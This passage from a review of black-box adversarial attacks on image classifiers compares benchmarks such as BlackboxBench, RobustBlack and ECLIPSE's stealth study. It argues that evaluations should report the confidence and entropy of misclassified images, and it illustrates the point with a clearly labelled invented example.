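Counting failures at the query limit widens Square Attack's mean lead over RIBA on Inception v3 from 18 queries to 57, although their success rates differ by only four pictures in 1,000. The effect is much larger on a well-defended model, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where RIBA changed the label of 18 out of 100 pictures. RIBA's mean was 1,117 queries for those successes, but about 8,400 with the 82 failures counted at the limit. A full-access PGD attack also succeeded on 18%, but with so few pictures the true rate for either attack could plausibly be from 12% to 27%.

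RIBA uses the margin as its reward. Krone and colleagues left out κ, which sets how far the wrong class must lead, because RIBA stops at the first wrong label. They do not report how confident the classifier was in its wrong labels.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) counts a failed attack as having used the maximum number of queries allowed. Its attack paints thin coloured rectangles over a small part of the picture, keeping those that most reduce the probability of the original label. The paper compares it with other attacks that cover part of the picture, but not with Square Attack, which makes faint changes across the whole image. On 500 ImageNet pictures, with a ResNet-50 target and about 2% of the picture covered, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% with an average of 796 queries.

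The size of STROKE's lead over IMPACT, its strongest competitor, depends on where IMPACT's figures come from. IMPACT's published result was 96.4% success with 1,044 queries. When Gupta and colleagues reran IMPACT on their own pictures and hardware, it reached 95.8% with 839 queries, so STROKE's advantage shrank from 248 queries to 43. STROKE was still about 100 times faster, taking 0.22 seconds per picture compared with 22.5 for IMPACT.

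STROKE also applies the 2% limit to the batch as a whole, adding rectangles until average coverage reaches 2%. That average includes pictures it has already solved with less coverage, so difficult pictures can end up with more than 2% covered. This helps STROKE against competitors that must respect the limit on every picture.

An attack that lowers only the original label's probability might spread the freed probability over several classes, as class drift would suggest. Gupta and colleagues mention high-confidence misclassifications, but they report success, queries and time, not confidence or entropy.

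### BlackboxBench and the pictures that resist every attack

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks under common conditions. They ran 14,950 evaluations, each testing one attack on one model in one setting. The settings include targeted and untargeted attacks under L-infinity and L2 limits. They ran the query attacks on six CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, some of them adversarially trained. The most effective query attacks used a substitute model to guide their queries. MCG did best among attacks that use the model's scores, and CISA did best among those that use only its predicted labels.

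Zheng and colleagues compare how well architectures resist query attacks by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate. If the average includes queries spent on failed attempts, this ratio is the total queries per success, which allows a fair comparison of attacks A and B above. By this measure, two newer designs, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, were generally harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

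Some pictures resisted every attack or took a very large number of queries. Zheng and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images, coloured by predicted class, and found that these pictures lay far from any decision boundary. Pictures that were easy to attack lay close to boundaries, often with several other classes nearby. The slices also showed more fragmented class regions for ResNet-50 and VGG-19 than for the newer designs. That fits the query results, but a few two-dimensional slices are weak evidence about a space with about 150,000 dimensions.

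These easy pictures may also be the best candidates for low-confidence misclassification, since several classes share the top score where their regions meet. However, the slices show only which class scores highest, not by how much.

The benchmark's rankings by average success hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues replaced the 1,000 ImageNet pictures with other random sets of 1,000. Results for individual pictures varied widely, even within a class, so average success is a poor guide to how an attack will do on a particular picture.

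A transfer test covered all 144 pairings of 12 models from four families. Adversarial images transferred fairly well within each family. Between families, a model's basic design was an unreliable guide to transfer, because images transferred well between ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions, and Swin, which is a transformer. Similarity between the perturbations that worked against each model was a better predictor.

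BlackboxBench scores query attacks on success rate and on the mean and median number of queries, and it scores transfer attacks on success rate. None of these metrics measures confidence or entropy. Its general objective for score-based attacks is the margin loss, and the attack stops as soon as a wrong class scores as high as the correct one, so the objective does not reward spreading probability evenly across the classes.

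### Defended models and mismatched attackers

Attacks that do well against ordinary models can fail almost completely against defended ones. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran black-box attacks on ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. TREMBA, which combines queries with substitute models, changed 89.6% of labels on an ordinary ResNet-50 but only 3.6% on an adversarially trained one. The table gives success rates in per cent for five defended models and includes AutoAttack, which has full access to the model, for comparison.

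| Defended model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip (labels only) | TREMBA | LGV (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0 | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Square Attack was by far the strongest black-box attack on these models, but it caused at most two-fifths as many errors as AutoAttack. An attacker who plans to change the label first and then flatten the output would rarely reach the second stage. An attacker using Square Attack on Swin-L would reach it on about one picture in twelve.

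The ranking also depends on the substitute models. TREMBA and LGV used ordinary, undefended substitutes in these tests. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained substitutes, the success rate of BASES, another attack that combines substitutes with queries, rose from 1.3% to 12.6% on Swin-L, which is higher than Square Attack's rate in the table. Against an undefended target, robust substitutes lowered success rates by an average of 35 percentage points. A benchmark that fixes one set of substitutes therefore measures both the quality of the attack and how well the substitutes match the target.

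RobustBlack ranks attacks by success rate alone. It counts any change in the predicted label as a success, which would include changing a wrong label to the right one unless the test excludes images the model already misclassifies. It does not show whether the models were confident or unsure about the few successful images.

*SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks by Suya and colleagues, criticises evaluations that rely only on success rate and number of queries. Suya and colleagues want researchers to examine how success varies between images and tasks, and to compare attacks that have the same information. Some papers claim progress over an earlier attack that had less information. When Suya and colleagues gave one such attack the substitute models available to the newer attack, the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared. They also recommend comparing transfer attacks after equal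 running time instead of equal numbers of steps, because an attack with faster steps can take more of them in the same time.

One of their experiments shows that extra information does not always produce a better attack. They adapted Square Attack to a service that returns only the top label and its confidence, then ran targeted attacks with up to 100,000 queries. The adapted attack clearly beat the best earlier attack for that setting, but SignFlip, which ignores the confidence, mostly did better still. The confidence score may be of little use to an attacker who only wants to change the label, though one who wants low confidence still needs it.

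The review's recommendations would make success rates more informative, but they don't include measuring the confidence or entropy of successful images.

### How a model's confidence distorts its success rate

A model's confidence can affect its benchmark result even when nobody reports that confidence. Schwinn and colleagues attacked 19 robust CIFAR-10 models with full access and several loss functions. Most had an average confidence of about 0.67 on clean images, but two were much more confident, at about 0.95, and two were unusually unsure. A standard evaluation using cross-entropy overestimated the robustness of these four models.

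The causes are numerical. One of the overconfident models had such large logits that the loss rounded to zero, leaving no gradient for the attack to follow. In the underconfident models, the logits were so close together that the loss barely changed from step to step. The table shows the percentage accuracy of these four models, and of one with ordinary confidence, after attacks with three different losses. Jitter, Schwinn and colleagues' own loss, rescales the logits to a fixed range and adds random noise to the outputs.

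| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, very large logits | 19.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Overconfident | 50.1 | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| Underconfident (first) | 52.3 | 47.8 | 7.5 |
| Underconfident (second) | 61.6 | 55.4 | 54.5 |
| Ordinary confidence | 45.8 | 46.0 | 44.5 |

The first underconfident model appears more robust than the ordinary one when attacked with the cross-entropy loss, but it has almost no robustness against Jitter, and a longer run lowered its accuracy to 1%. Although these attacks had full access to the model, score-based attacks that use the same losses could have similar problems, especially if the service rounds its probabilities.

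The few wrong classes that attacks reached included both look-alikes, such as cats and dogs, and classes with similar backgrounds, such as planes and ships. Schwinn and colleagues added noise to the Jitter attack to make it try other classes, and it reached more of them on the model they examined.

This variety is across pictures, not within a single output. Before it finds an error, Jitter increases the distance between the rescaled probabilities and the correct answer, which favours confident errors. If the true class has no probability left, that distance is 1.41 when one wrong class has all the probability and 1.05 when nine wrong classes share it equally.

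### Stealth as a measure of success

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared four attacks by whether a detector or a person would notice the changes and whether the images still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression. The attacks were SimBA, SimBA-DCT, Square Attack and the paper's own method, ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE estimates gradients from queries, blurs them and concentrates on the parts of the picture that are important to a substitute model's classification. The goal of each attack was to make a ResNet-152 classify 150 cat pictures as dogs.

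The detector checked each picture's frequencies for unusual patterns. In a separate survey, 127 people rated pictures from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered).

| Attack | Detector AUC | Ratings of 0 or 1 | Lost less than 0.3 confidence after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 62.6% | 89.3% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 27.2% | 4.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 82.3% | 4.7% |
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 8.9% | 26.7% |

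Square Attack, the usual standard for query efficiency, was the easiest to detect and the most visible. Square Attack and SimBA-DCT needed fewer queries than ECLIPSE and SimBA, but Square Attack failed on 13 of the 150 pictures. ECLIPSE needed a median of 8,125 queries, about as many as SimBA. The detector did no better than chance on ECLIPSE's images, and only SimBA-DCT's looked more natural to people. The survey used an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and the other tests used 0.1, so the columns describe different sets of images. Most respondents were probably under 30, since Panebianco and colleagues recruited them through a student mailing list and social media.

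Unlike the other benchmarks, this one measures the confidence of adversarial images, but it counts a loss of confidence as a failure. ECLIPSE stops only when the wrong class scores above 0.5, which rules out a flat output. Panebianco and colleagues describe the 89.3% in the last column as adversarial success, but an image that falls from 0.52 to 0.27 would count towards that figure even if the label became correct again. The detector examines only the picture, so its results don't show how many images a confidence threshold would reject.

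### What a fair test would report

These benchmarks could not identify an attack that was good at producing low-confidence misclassifications. The measures below would identify such an attack. They are a proposal based on the evidence, not an existing standard.

- **Success rate:** the share of correctly labelled pictures that end with a wrong label within a fixed perturbation budget.
- **Confidence and entropy at success:** both values for every mislabelled image. An average confidence of 0.5 could come from boundary examples or from a mixture of outputs at 0.85 and 0.15.
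- **Share accepted at a fixed clean rejection rate:** how many of the errors pass a threshold that rejects, say, 4% of clean pictures. This allows for differences in how confident models normally are.
- **Transfer:** how often another model gives the same wrong label, any wrong label, or low confidence, and how often it gives a wrong label with low confidence.
- **Queries:** the mean with failures counted at the limit, where a run fails if it doesn't reach the attacker's actual goal.
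- **Results after calibration:** the same figures after rescaling the logits on clean pictures and resetting the threshold.

Suppose two attacks each alter 1,000 images to fool a ten-class model, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The first-error attack stops at the first wrong label. The flat-output attack continues until it produces a low-confidence misclassification, meaning that the label is wrong, confidence is below 0.5, and entropy is at least 1.84 (80% of the maximum). All the figures are invented. The transfer rates are shares of the images that each attack made the first model mislabel.

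| Measure | First-error attack | Flat-output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 980 | 850 |
| Mean confidence of the errors | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Mean entropy of the errors | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| Errors the threshold accepts | 700 | 40 |
| Low-confidence misclassifications | 30 | 780 |
| The same after calibration | 20 | 690 |
| Transfer: same wrong label | 27% | 14% |
| Transfer: any wrong label | 30% | 45% |
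| Transfer: low confidence, any label | 5% | 50% |
| Transfer: wrong label with low confidence | 2% | 33% |
| Mean queries per picture | 347 | 2,668 |
| Queries per low-confidence misclassification | 11,567 | 3,421 |

A conventional benchmark would rank the first-error attack higher, because it changes a larger share of labels, by 13 percentage points, and uses about an eighth of the queries. But the flat-output attack produces 26 times as many low-confidence misclassifications and needs less than a third as many queries for each one. An attacker who wants the system to act on a wrong label should choose the first-error attack, since 700 of its errors pass the threshold, compared with 40 from the flat-output attack.

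The entropy cut-off is arbitrary, and a different one would change the counts. Researchers could avoid depending on a single cut-off by publishing the confidence and entropy of every mislabelled image. This would take little extra computation because they run the target models themselves. They already have the probabilities when they test score-based attacks, and label-only or transfer attacks require at most one more run of the model per image.
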